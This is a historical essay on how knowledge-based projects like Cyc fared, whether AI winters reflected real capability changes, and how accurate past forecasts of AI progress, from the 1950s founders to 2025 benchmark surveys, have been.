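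The same magazine says Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from the industrial consortium that first housed Cyc. This is hard to reconcile with Lenat's statement that the project had used one person-century by 1995, an average of about nine people. The larger figures probably describe the whole consortium.

On Liu's numbers, an assertion cost about $6.70 and took about eight minutes of work, if a person-year is 2,000 hours. These averages are unreliable because they add together dollars from five decades without adjusting for inflation, and they include the cost of writing the engine and serving customers. The number of assertions is also a poor measure of knowledge, as Lenat pointed out. Cyc had about a thousand assertions such as "surgeons are doctors" and one general rule that professions seldom overlap. Writing out the same knowledge pair by pair, as in "surgeons are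 rarely masons", would have taken another million assertions and made the average cost per assertion look far lower.

Cyc's first million assertions took 100 person-years, or 12 minutes each. The other 29 million took the remaining 1,900 person-years, or just under 8 minutes each. The human time per assertion therefore fell by about a third, but it should have fallen to almost nothing if Cyc had begun to learn by reading. These figures are rough, and the true improvement may have been larger because the later staff also worked on customers' projects, but a system that could read for itself is unlikely to have stopped at 30 million assertions.

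### How much the failure of Cyc proves

Cyc was one project, run for forty years according to one man's ideas. Liu describes it as secretive and insular, and notes that it never performed on public benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell how far it got. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it. Perhaps a different team or notation would have done better.

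Lenat put the critical mass at a million assertions, and Cyc reached 30 million without any sign of the change he expected. The threshold could always be higher than whatever anyone has tried, so nobody can rule out that 30 million was too few. At Cyc's average rate, a billion assertions would take almost 67,000 person-years and $6.7 billion, which is a lot to spend when the threshold may not exist.

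Maintenance does not explain much either. XCON's rules went out of date because DEC kept bringing out new products, but the common-sense facts in Cyc, such as that people's noses are visible, have not changed since 1984. Cyc should have needed little of this maintenance, and it still did not take off. This suggests that the trouble was in entering enough knowledge by hand, or in what a program could do with that knowledge once it was there.

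The history of expert systems and Cyc is therefore good evidence against trying to reach general AI by having people write down what they know until the program can continue by itself. It is much weaker evidence against approaches in which a program gets its knowledge in some other way. Lenat rejected those in the early 1980s, arguing that no program could learn from text without already having common sense. He based this on reasoning rather than an experiment, and Cyc never tested it. Large language models, which learn from text without hand-written knowledge of this kind, can now usually tell whether the police or the demonstrators feared violence.

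## What rose and fell in the AI booms and winters?

Funding and public interest don't measure what AI programs can do. The technology could have improved during a winter or stood still during a boom. Tracking funding, public interest and technical capability separately helps show whether either happened.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

The first big funding cut was to machine translation. American military, scientific and intelligence agencies had spent about a decade funding research on translating Russian by computer. In 1964 they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review the work.

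Hutchins (1996) shows in *ALPAC* that much of *Language and Machines* (1966), the ALPAC report known for pronouncing machine translation hopeless, concerned the supply of human translators. The government had no unfilled posts for translators, and more than 500 were on the register in the Washington area. The Air Force's machine translation system was also slower than outside contractors, who could deliver a document in 65 days. The system took 109 days, mainly because people had to correct its output and prepare it for use.

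The committee also compared costs, assuming that people need twice as long to read raw machine output as to read a good human translation. Because readers' time costs money, a human translator was cheaper if a document had more than 20 readers.

The committee concluded that useful machine translation of general scientific text did not exist and was not "in immediate prospect". It printed sentences from a 1954 demonstration alongside recent output and observed that the older ones were easier to read. The 1954 program could handle only a small set of chosen sentences, while the later programs had to translate text that nobody had prepared for them, so the comparison does not show that the technology got worse over those ten years. Hutchins considers the comparison perhaps a major flaw in the committee's method.

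Hutchins credits the report with ending substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years, though the cutoff was less abrupt than people remember. Georgetown University, whose system the committee criticised by name, had received nothing since 1963, while a project at the University of Texas continued until 1975. The funding was probably also smaller than people remember. The committee's figure of $20 million over ten years included computer equipment, research abroad and the committee's own expenses, and Hutchins thinks American research received closer to $12–13 million.

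Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor. But the case for cutting funding also rested on human translators being cheap and plentiful, and the committee admitted that it might have taken a different view if there had been a pressing need. In *Machine Translation*, Hutchins dates the revival of the research to the 1980s.

### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

In the usual story, the founders of AI promised too much and their sponsors lost patience. Technology's Stories, an online history publication, recounts that the promised thinking machines had not appeared by 1970, so ARPA, the Pentagon agency that paid for most American AI research, began to cut funding. The Lighthill report of 1973 then turned these cuts into a winter that lasted until about 1980.

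Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no expertise in AI, wrote his report for Britain's Science Research Council. He approved of practical work on industrial automation and of computer models that might help explain the brain, but he opposed the more ambitious attempt to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence. He was especially critical of robotics. According to one of the histories Muehlhauser quotes, the British government later ended its support for AI research in all but two universities.

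In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, the historian Thomas Haigh disputes much of the usual story. He writes that Lighthill was commissioned to justify withdrawing money from a single laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. If that is right, the report was as much a result of lost confidence as a cause of it.

The effect in the United States is also uncertain. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Lighthill's report prompted the Defense Department to review its AI programme, and DARPA (formerly ARPA) moved money from robotics to work with a definite military purpose. This hurt SRI, the Californian institute that had built the robot Shakey. But *Funding a Revolution* also reports that funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not fall much when the agency tightened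 its control of AI research from 1969. The agency did, however, demand more interim reports and tangible results.

Some of the pressure on AI funding had nothing to do with AI. During the Vietnam War, Congress restricted the military to funding research with a direct military use, regardless of its scientific merit. The National Research Council dates this to 1969, and Haigh to 1973. If an AI lab lost funding for this reason, the loss is not evidence about how well its research was going.

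Haigh's evidence suggests that the field grew during the supposed AI winter of the 1970s. The Association for Computing Machinery's (ACM) special-interest group for AI grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, near the end of that period. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. In Google's counts of words in books, the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common throughout the 1970s. Its growth had stalled in the mid-1960s, which most histories treat as a golden age.

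These figures are good evidence that interest in AI did not collapse, but much weaker evidence about research. Anyone in computing could join the group out of curiosity, and membership doesn't measure a lab's funding or whether its programs worked. Computer science was also growing fast. According to another of Haigh's columns in Communications of the ACM, the number of American bachelor's degrees in the subject rose from 2,388 at the start of the 1970s to 15,121 ten years later, which is about 20% a year. The AI group grew by about 23% a year, so it may have done little more than keep up with the supply of graduates. Haigh allows that the few elite labs that relied on DARPA may have suffered while the rest of the field grew.

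Participants remember the late 1970s differently. Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser quotes, calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" and says the promise of applications kept up overall funding. Danny Hillis found MIT's AI lab growing explosively when he visited in 1974, but by the time he joined it a few years later, the researchers' methods weren't working on larger problems. Both may be right, since a field can attract money and people while its members are finding out how hard the problems are.

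DARPA stopped funding speech recognition just as the systems were getting better. In 1971 it began spending $3 million a year to develop systems that could understand continuous speech, with a target vocabulary of 1,000 words. Five years later, according to the National Research Council, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came close to the original goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled in advance exactly how to test the systems. Some of DARPA's managers thought the project had failed, and the agency cancelled the planned second phase. It did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984.

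### How the boom of the 1980s fed itself

In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, including work on letting people use them in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the builders of DENDRAL, campaigned for an American response. He warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the US government invested massively in expert systems. He also had a commercial interest in them, having co-founded three companies.

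DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, planning to spend $1 billion over ten years. It eventually spent slightly more, according to War on the Rocks, a defence-policy website. The agency promised Congress direct military applications: a self-driving land vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. Britain started its own programme, Alvey, which restored the funding the government had cut after Lighthill's report. Japan had become a competitor since the cuts, though no great advance had vindicated AI.

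About 60% of DARPA's money was for industry, and it attracted venture capital. Start-ups sold software for building expert systems. Much of it ran on Lisp machines, which were expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. Two companies that came out of MIT made these machines. New expert systems gave customers a reason to buy more hardware, and the sales made the industry look more solid to investors. One founder, Peter Hart, recalled that new companies were forming at "what seemed like one a week".

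Federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, by the National Research Council's figures. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The number of trained researchers could not grow nearly that fast. At the 1984 panel on AI's prospects, Roger Schank said someone from DARPA had told him the agency had more money for science than scientists to spend it.

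The parts of the boom had supported one another, so trouble in one weakened the others. Sun Microsystems and others brought out general-purpose workstations that undercut the Lisp machines, and KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter* dates layoffs at Symbolics, a Lisp machine manufacturer, to May 1988. Expert-system software soon ran on cheaper computers too, but by then customers had begun to doubt its usefulness. DARPA's contractors were struggling to meet their milestones. The agency abandoned the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and later shifted its attention from AI to supercomputers for tasks such as modelling the weather. Budget cuts under President Reagan also played a part. Japan's Fifth Generation project presented its final results in 1992, which KubeDojo describes as research prototypes with no commercial product among them.

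It is harder to say how much money disappeared. Federal AI spending was still rising in 1988, after DARPA had given up on the vehicle. The DARPA budget that included its basic AI research fell from $35 million a year in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, but a separate applied programme for intelligent systems and software received about $60 million in 1995. A 1997 review cited by the National Research Council valued the North American market for expert systems at roughly $250 million, or 70% of all commercial AI. That implies a total commercial market of about $360 million, far below the billions of 1988, though the two figures may not cover the same products or countries.

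The winter was also not worldwide. In South Korea, funding for AI and publications about it rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to Communications of the ACM.

### What people expected of the boom

The speakers on the 1984 panel disagreed about whether a winter was coming, as the transcript by McDermott and colleagues shows, although the panel is sometimes remembered as having predicted one. Schank feared a collapse, while B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected "an AI dusk". Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out among the companies but thought government funding would continue and probably increase. John McDermott, the designer of XCON, doubted that disappointed customers would abandon AI, because he thought they would learn what it could and could not do.

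Ohlander was right for about four years. After that, events came closest to the worst case that Drew McDermott had described and thought improbable, though they were less severe because some of the companies survived and DARPA kept funding AI research. The panel shows that leading researchers knew expectations might be too high, but not that they could tell when, or whether, the money would disappear.

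Whether the bust discredited forecasts of general AI depends on what people expected. Muehlhauser thinks they mostly expected useful narrow programs. One piece of evidence for this is the recollection of Daniel Crevier, a historian of AI, that in the early 1980s general AI seemed many years away, while systems that captured an expert's decisions on a narrow task seemed close. A 1984 article in *Fortune* called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering, but predicted that they would outdo human experts in only a few very specialised applications. John McDermott told the panel that when people asked him about possible systems, he often had a more ambitious idea than they did of what the systems could do.

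There is also some evidence against Muehlhauser's view. A 1982 *Fortune* article he mentions opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution and asking whether a breakthrough was near. He dismisses this as a hook, because the rest of the article was about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. An example from the panel is harder to dismiss. Schank described a property developer, with a doctorate in biology, who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-systems companies. The developer believed that these programs contained everything a person knows, and that a computer running one would therefore be "just like a person". When Schank said that nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer replied that this was what expert systems were.

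Some investors probably did think they were buying something close to a mind. But they are unlikely to have supplied most of the money, since firms such as DEC were paying for help with specific jobs and could check whether they got it. Muehlhauser is therefore probably right about most of the funding, in which case the bust did little to discredit forecasts of general AI.

### What improved during the winter

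Speech recognition is a useful test because there are figures for vocabulary size from before, during and after the boom. The figures below are all from the National Research Council.

| Date | Vocabulary | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 10 spoken digits | One digit at a time |
| 1970 | A few hundred words | A pause after each word; trained on one speaker |
| Late 1970s | 1,000 words | Continuous speech; about an hour of mainframe time per sentence |
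| 1988 | 8,000 words | A pause after each word; personal computer |
| 1990 | 5,000 words | Continuous speech; demonstration on a personal computer |
| 1997 | 23,000 words | Continuous speech; product on sale for personal computers |

The vocabulary that continuous speech recognition systems could handle grew fivefold in the dozen or so years before 1990, and almost fivefold again in the next seven, which were winter years by any account. Vocabulary is an imperfect measure because it leaves out error rates, but going from taking an hour per sentence on a mainframe to handling ordinary dictation on a desktop computer was clearly a large advance.

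The last four rows of the table describe programs by James and Janet Baker, who had worked on DARPA's speech project in the 1970s. Most of their colleagues gave programs rules of English and information about the speaker, but the Bakers relied instead on statistics, such as the probability that one word follows another. They next worked at Exxon and IBM, which were slow to make products or left the business, so in 1982 the Bakers founded their own company, Dragon Systems.

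Speech recognition, however, was funded while it improved. DARPA resumed its support in 1984 and continued it well into the late 1990s, including a series of contracts for Dragon. Spending on AI as a whole fell during the winter, but funding for speech recognition was largely unaffected. Speech recognition is therefore good evidence that capability could rise during a winter, but it doesn't show how much progress would have been possible without funding.

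IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, in the middle of what *Communications of the ACM* calls a two-decade slump, but a single milestone doesn't give a rate of improvement. Machine translation had also partly recovered its reputation. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1994 conference report in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, mentions remarkable success in translating restricted kinds of text, such as company manuals, with no human help.

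Neural networks had gone through their own winter after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple networks could not do certain things. Funding fell to almost nothing, and Elaine Rich's 1983 AI textbook dismissed the approach in two sentences. Research revived during the 1980s, but mainstream AI had become so closely identified with rules and symbols that the researchers called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition instead. Anyone who judged progress by the fortunes of the field called "AI" would have missed much of the research that led to today's systems.

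Public attention could be a misleading guide to progress in AI. Mentions of AI in books fell steeply in the 1990s, and by 2010, two years before AlexNet won its image-recognition contest, they were less than a third as common as at their peak and still falling.

### How far a funding cycle is a capability cycle

| Period | Money | Public attention | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1980 | Fell in Britain and in US robotics; elsewhere disputed | Rose | Rose in speech recognition |
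| 1980–1988 | Rose steeply | Rose steeply | Rose, mainly on narrow tasks |
| 1988–1997 | Fell in the US, by an uncertain amount | Fell steeply | Rose in speech recognition, chess and restricted translation |

Money and attention moved together from 1980 onwards, but probably not before. Capability rose in all three periods, at least in the fields listed, but these fields had well-known successes and others would look worse. Expert systems did not become much broader, and Cyc never began to learn by reading. No single measure covers all of AI in these decades, so nobody can say whether its average rate of progress slowed during the winters.

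Sponsors judge a system against what they expected of it, or what else they could buy, rather than by how fast it is improving. Suppose a program could do 10% of a job last year and can do 20% this year, but its sponsor had expected 50%. Its capability has doubled, but it may well lose its funding. ALPAC compared machine translation with cheap human translators, and buyers compared Lisp machines with Sun workstations. Both technologies could have been improving quickly and still have lost the comparison.

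A bust is still some evidence about capability. The self-driving vehicle and other parts of Strategic Computing fell short of what DARPA had promised Congress. When buyers who can check the results stop paying, we can reasonably infer that the systems were worth less to them than they had hoped. We need further evidence to tell whether the systems had stopped improving, and for speech recognition we have it. After the dispute over HARPY, DARPA and the researchers agreed on testing methods, and the agency held evaluations every year. In 1990, those tests would have been far more informative than DARPA's budget about whether speech recognition was improving.

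## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Most early AI forecasts had no agreed test, unlike DARPA's later speech programs. Later writers have also quoted some of the best-known forecasts without the surrounding sentences.

### What the founders predicted

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship and write music that critics would take seriously. He also expected machines to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, but he gave no date more specific than "in a visible future".

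People more often quote Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". That prediction was about as bold as it sounds, and it was wrong. Muehlhauser doubts that it was about human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. But comparative advantage is about relative cost, so a person can keep a job that a machine could also do if the machine is worth more doing something else.

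The mathematician I. J. Good gave more exact forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he predicted that a machine that could design better machines would arrive in 1978. In 1970 he expected a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity in 1994, give or take ten years. These dates were 20, 16 and 24 years away at the time, so by his own estimates the goal was no closer in 1970 than in 1959.

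Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying this, and the quotation may not be genuine. The journalist, Brad Darrach, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described watching the robot Shakey hurry from office to office, although one of the researchers he visited said nobody had demonstrated anything for him. Minsky later claimed to have shared John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of him saying so before 1981, so it is hard to know what he expected in 1970.

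These optimists were probably not typical of the field. Most early papers on AI give no timetable. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant in the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique in 1965. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write down a date.

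### An early survey and a collection of predictions

The oldest known survey gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers thought. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field said when they expected computers with intelligence at the adult human level. Donald Michie published their answers in 1973:

| Expected wait | Share of respondents | Implied date |
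|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The largest group was right that nobody would build such a system by 2022. If the answers in the middle group were evenly spread, the median was about 42 years, or 2014. This was too early, but by much less than Simon's or Good's dates. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were.

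In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that predictors most often put it 15 to 25 years ahead. Expert predictions looked no different from amateur ones, or from past predictions that had failed. All three of Good's dates also fall within that range. If people say "about twenty years" whatever the state of the technology, their answer is very weak evidence about when general AI will arrive.

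Muehlhauser warns against drawing strong conclusions from collections of forecasts like this one. Of the 65 individual forecasts he sorted, 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a tight-knit group of futurists who got to know each other in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together these make up 71% of the forecasts. The people who assembled the collection worked with an institute co-founded by one of the futurists, so they may have included the forecasts that were easiest for them to find. The 18 futurists discussed the question on the same mailing lists, so their forecasts aren't independent. A search among machine-learning researchers might have found a different pattern.

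### Robin Hanson's centuries

Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, tried to get round the problem by not asking for dates. From 2012 he asked people with about twenty years' experience in a branch of AI how far it had come in that time, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, puts his own branch, reasoning with probabilities, at 5–10%, and the colleagues he asked first roughly agreed. He then took what he called an outside view, a forecast from the record alone that doesn't analyse how the technology works:

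years still to go = (years spent ÷ share of the distance covered) − years spent

If a field has covered 5% of the distance in 20 years, the whole journey takes 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years, and 380 remain. At 10% the whole journey takes 200 years, and 180 remain. The answers varied a great deal from one specialist to the next:

| Specialist | Field | Year asked | Share covered in 20 years | Implied years to go |
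|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | 2013 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Claire Cardie | Language processing | 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | 2013 | Already past human level | 0 |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
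| Henry Kautz | Language processing | 2016 | 10% | 180 |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* collects about 15 of these answers and gets a median of 372 years from 2020. It applies the same arithmetic to the 107 usable answers from a larger 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers and gets 36 years.

Much of this tenfold gap seems to come from who answered. Hanson pointed out that he had asked only people with twenty years in their field. Only eight people in the 2016 survey had that much experience, and their answers imply 142 years, while the answers of those with less than ten years' experience imply 24. Newcomers may exaggerate the importance of what they have seen, or most of the progress may have been recent enough to fall within a short career. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress in their field was accelerating, compared with four of the nine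 specialists who answered that question for Hanson.

The formula assumes that a field covers the same share of the distance every year. Suppose an account starts with $1,000 and doubles every two years, and its owner wants $1 million. After ten years it holds $32,000, about 3% of the goal. Hanson's method gives a total of over 300 years, but the account will pass $1 million in another ten. The owner's 3% estimate is correct, and the error comes entirely from assuming that progress is linear.

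The computing power available to AI researchers did grow like the account. It increased roughly a thousandfold over the twenty years that Hanson's first specialists were looking back on. If the future has to resemble those years, computing power would grow a thousandfold another 18.6 times in 372 years, or by a factor of 10^56. A more careful version assumes that computing gets ten times cheaper every 7.7 years and that budgets grow with the world economy at 3.5% a year, which gives 10^53. Training GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations. Human-level AI would therefore arrive when a single training run used 10^76 operations, far more than estimates of all the computation in the evolution of animal brains, and more than is likely to be physically possible. But evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, so that much computation can't be necessary.

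This reductio works only if computing power drove a good part of the progress. Someone who thinks the field was short of ideas can reply that extra computing power will be mostly irrelevant and that the estimate of centuries still holds. Hanson can't easily make this reply, because he has argued elsewhere that researchers find better algorithms largely because they have better hardware. He could say instead that computing power will stop growing, but he would then need an argument about the future of computing, and his method was appealing because it didn't require one.

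Kautz's extrapolation also fares badly in language processing, where it is easiest to check. In 2016 he thought the field had come 10% of the way to human level in twenty years, though he noted a sharp acceleration in the last five. At a constant rate, it would reach human level in 2196. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects on which experts in each subject would score about 89.8%. Exams test only part of what people do with language, but if the extrapolation were right, a model should not have come this close to expert scores within seven years.

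### Milestones with dates

Researchers have given much more precise forecasts in the past ten years, and the dates of many of those forecasts have now passed. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 experts who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing an essay for a high-school history class. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their median dates with what AI had achieved by 2023. The experts had been too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about another six. Their date for the history essay, 2023, was exactly right.

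The blog Planned Obsolescence points out that games and robotics progressed more slowly than the experts expected, while language and programming progressed faster.

Grace asked the same questions again in the summer of 2022, mostly of different people. This time nine milestones came sooner than expected and none came later. Any errors had to be in that direction, because the new survey's earliest median date was 2024 and Alexander graded it in 2023, before any milestone could be late. The one-sided result is therefore weaker evidence of a collapse in accuracy than it seems.

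There is better evidence that the 2022 answers were poor. The experts gave eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had already happened by the time of the survey. For example, the experts expected that a program would first play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and reached five more milestones, which the experts had expected to take between four and ten years.

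Alexander suspects that people answer such questions by how hard a task sounds, and give a moderately hard-sounding task five or ten years whatever the year of the survey. He connects this with Platt's law, the joke that human-level AI is always thirty years away. In the six years between the two surveys, the median milestone date moved three years later, about halfway between staying fixed and receding a year every year. If he is right, the experts did well in 2016 partly because five or ten years happened to be roughly correct. People who always give the same number of years will be too optimistic while the event is further away than that, and too pessimistic once it is closer.

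The wording of the question also had a large effect. In 2016 the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but it was 2138 when Grace asked about every occupation instead.

There are two reasons to doubt the even score for 2016. Alexander counts speech transcription and building a 3D model from a video as achieved when grading the 2016 survey, but not when grading the 2022 one. Without those two, the experts were too pessimistic about only four milestones. The score also dates from 2023, so it leaves out errors discovered later. The median forecast for when AI would prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews its author's forecasts from that January, including one that AI would not get a paper into such a journal that year. Within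 months the author decided that this forecast had failed, but then found the case more ambiguous on a closer look. If AI has reached this milestone, the 2016 median was about forty years too late.

### Contests with numerical answers

A benchmark is a standard set of problems for comparing AI systems. The accuracy of benchmark score forecasts is harder to dispute than that of milestone forecasts, because the error is the difference between the predicted and actual scores.

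In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They predicted what the best scores would be in June 2022 on MMLU and on MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions. According to Planned Obsolescence, they expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57%, but it reached 68%. They expected the best MATH score to rise from about 7% to about 13% and thought anything over 20% extremely unlikely, but it reached 50%. The gain was nearly twice the forecast on MMLU and about seven times the forecast on MATH.

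Steinhardt's own forecasts for MATH had been even lower. A year later he made new forecasts for July 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither was much of a surprise, apparently because he had learned from the first contest.

A broader set of questions gave a less lopsided result. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. Each forecast was a probability distribution over possible answers. If the forecasters had no bias, the true values should fall evenly across the percentiles of these distributions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no evidence that they didn't.

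Prieto then split the questions by subject. The forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but this could have been chance. One of the measures of computing power was a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, so errors in forecasting it are weak evidence about AI. Accuracy was poor in general, and about 30% of the forecasts did no better than treating every value in the permitted range as equally likely.

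The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 for 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, covering AI and other subjects such as renewable energy and bioweapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

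The institute's standing panel made a similar error more recently. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, apparently five years ahead of the forecast. However, a reader's comment on the result points out how small the test was. GPT-5.2 had solved 5 of 15 problems. Earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them. On a test of this size, two extra problems move the score by 13 percentage points.

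### Forecasts for 2025

The most detailed recent test of ordinary forecasters is a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents were fairly new to the field and had high expectations of AI. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
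|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; the human experts' score is 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
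| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their worst error was about revenue, which was almost twice what they expected. Part of this error arose because the survey's starting figure for OpenAI was several months old. But even tripling an up-to-date figure of $6.4 billion, the fastest growth that many respondents had in mind, would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, which is still much too low.

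They could also attach 80% ranges to their answers. If people judge their own uncertainty well, such ranges contain the truth 80% of the time. The ranges contained the truth 86–87% of the time for three of the benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for revenue.

Epoch also checked whether people who expected human-level machines by 2030 had forecast the benchmarks better than people who expected them later. Those who expected them later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Short-range accuracy is therefore limited evidence about when general AI will arrive. Two people can expect the same test scores next year and still disagree by decades about general AI, because one thinks the scores measure progress towards it and the other doesn't.

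A smaller group made much bolder forecasts for the same year. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, said the scenario's dates were close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. It is therefore reasonable to grade the scenario as a forecast.

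AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, so a year of predicted progress took about eighteen months. The least accurate benchmark forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, where scores were expected to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. They reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

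The authors got 65% by grouping 15 predictions into categories and giving each category equal weight, because 7 of the 15 were about computing power. If each prediction counts equally instead, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon for programming grew at 66% of the pace in the graph originally published with the scenario. That graph contained an error, and growth was 104% of the pace in a corrected version. The scenario was therefore either much too fast or almost exactly right on the measure that comes closest to a trend in general programming ability, depending on which graph is used.

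Their grade for how much AI speeds up AI research is also hard to interpret. It was low mainly because the authors lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. One of them later commented on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading, and that OpenAI's valuation, which had been behind, was now about on trend.

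In a 2021 blog post, Kokotajlo forecast the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reviews the post with admiration. He expected American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and a program that beats people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he expected never came. The reviewer helped write *AI 2027*, so an independent reader might have found more mistakes.

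*2025 in AI predictions* lists some forecasts that were further off. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics) in 2025. The post rates McLau's forecast false and Musk's mostly false, though AI's uneven abilities made Musk's hard to evaluate.

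### How one influential model went wrong

Most of these forecasts were judgements, so it is hard to say why they missed. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy is an exception, because she built her forecast from separate estimates of the cost of computing, how much people would spend on it, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Her median date for AI that can do everything people can was 2052, which she changed to 2040 two years later.

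Nobody can grade either date yet, but her estimates can be compared with what has happened since. According to a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, her estimates for spending and the price of computing were close, but her estimate for algorithms was much too low. She had assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the retrospective puts the actual rate at 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of 3.7 and 243.

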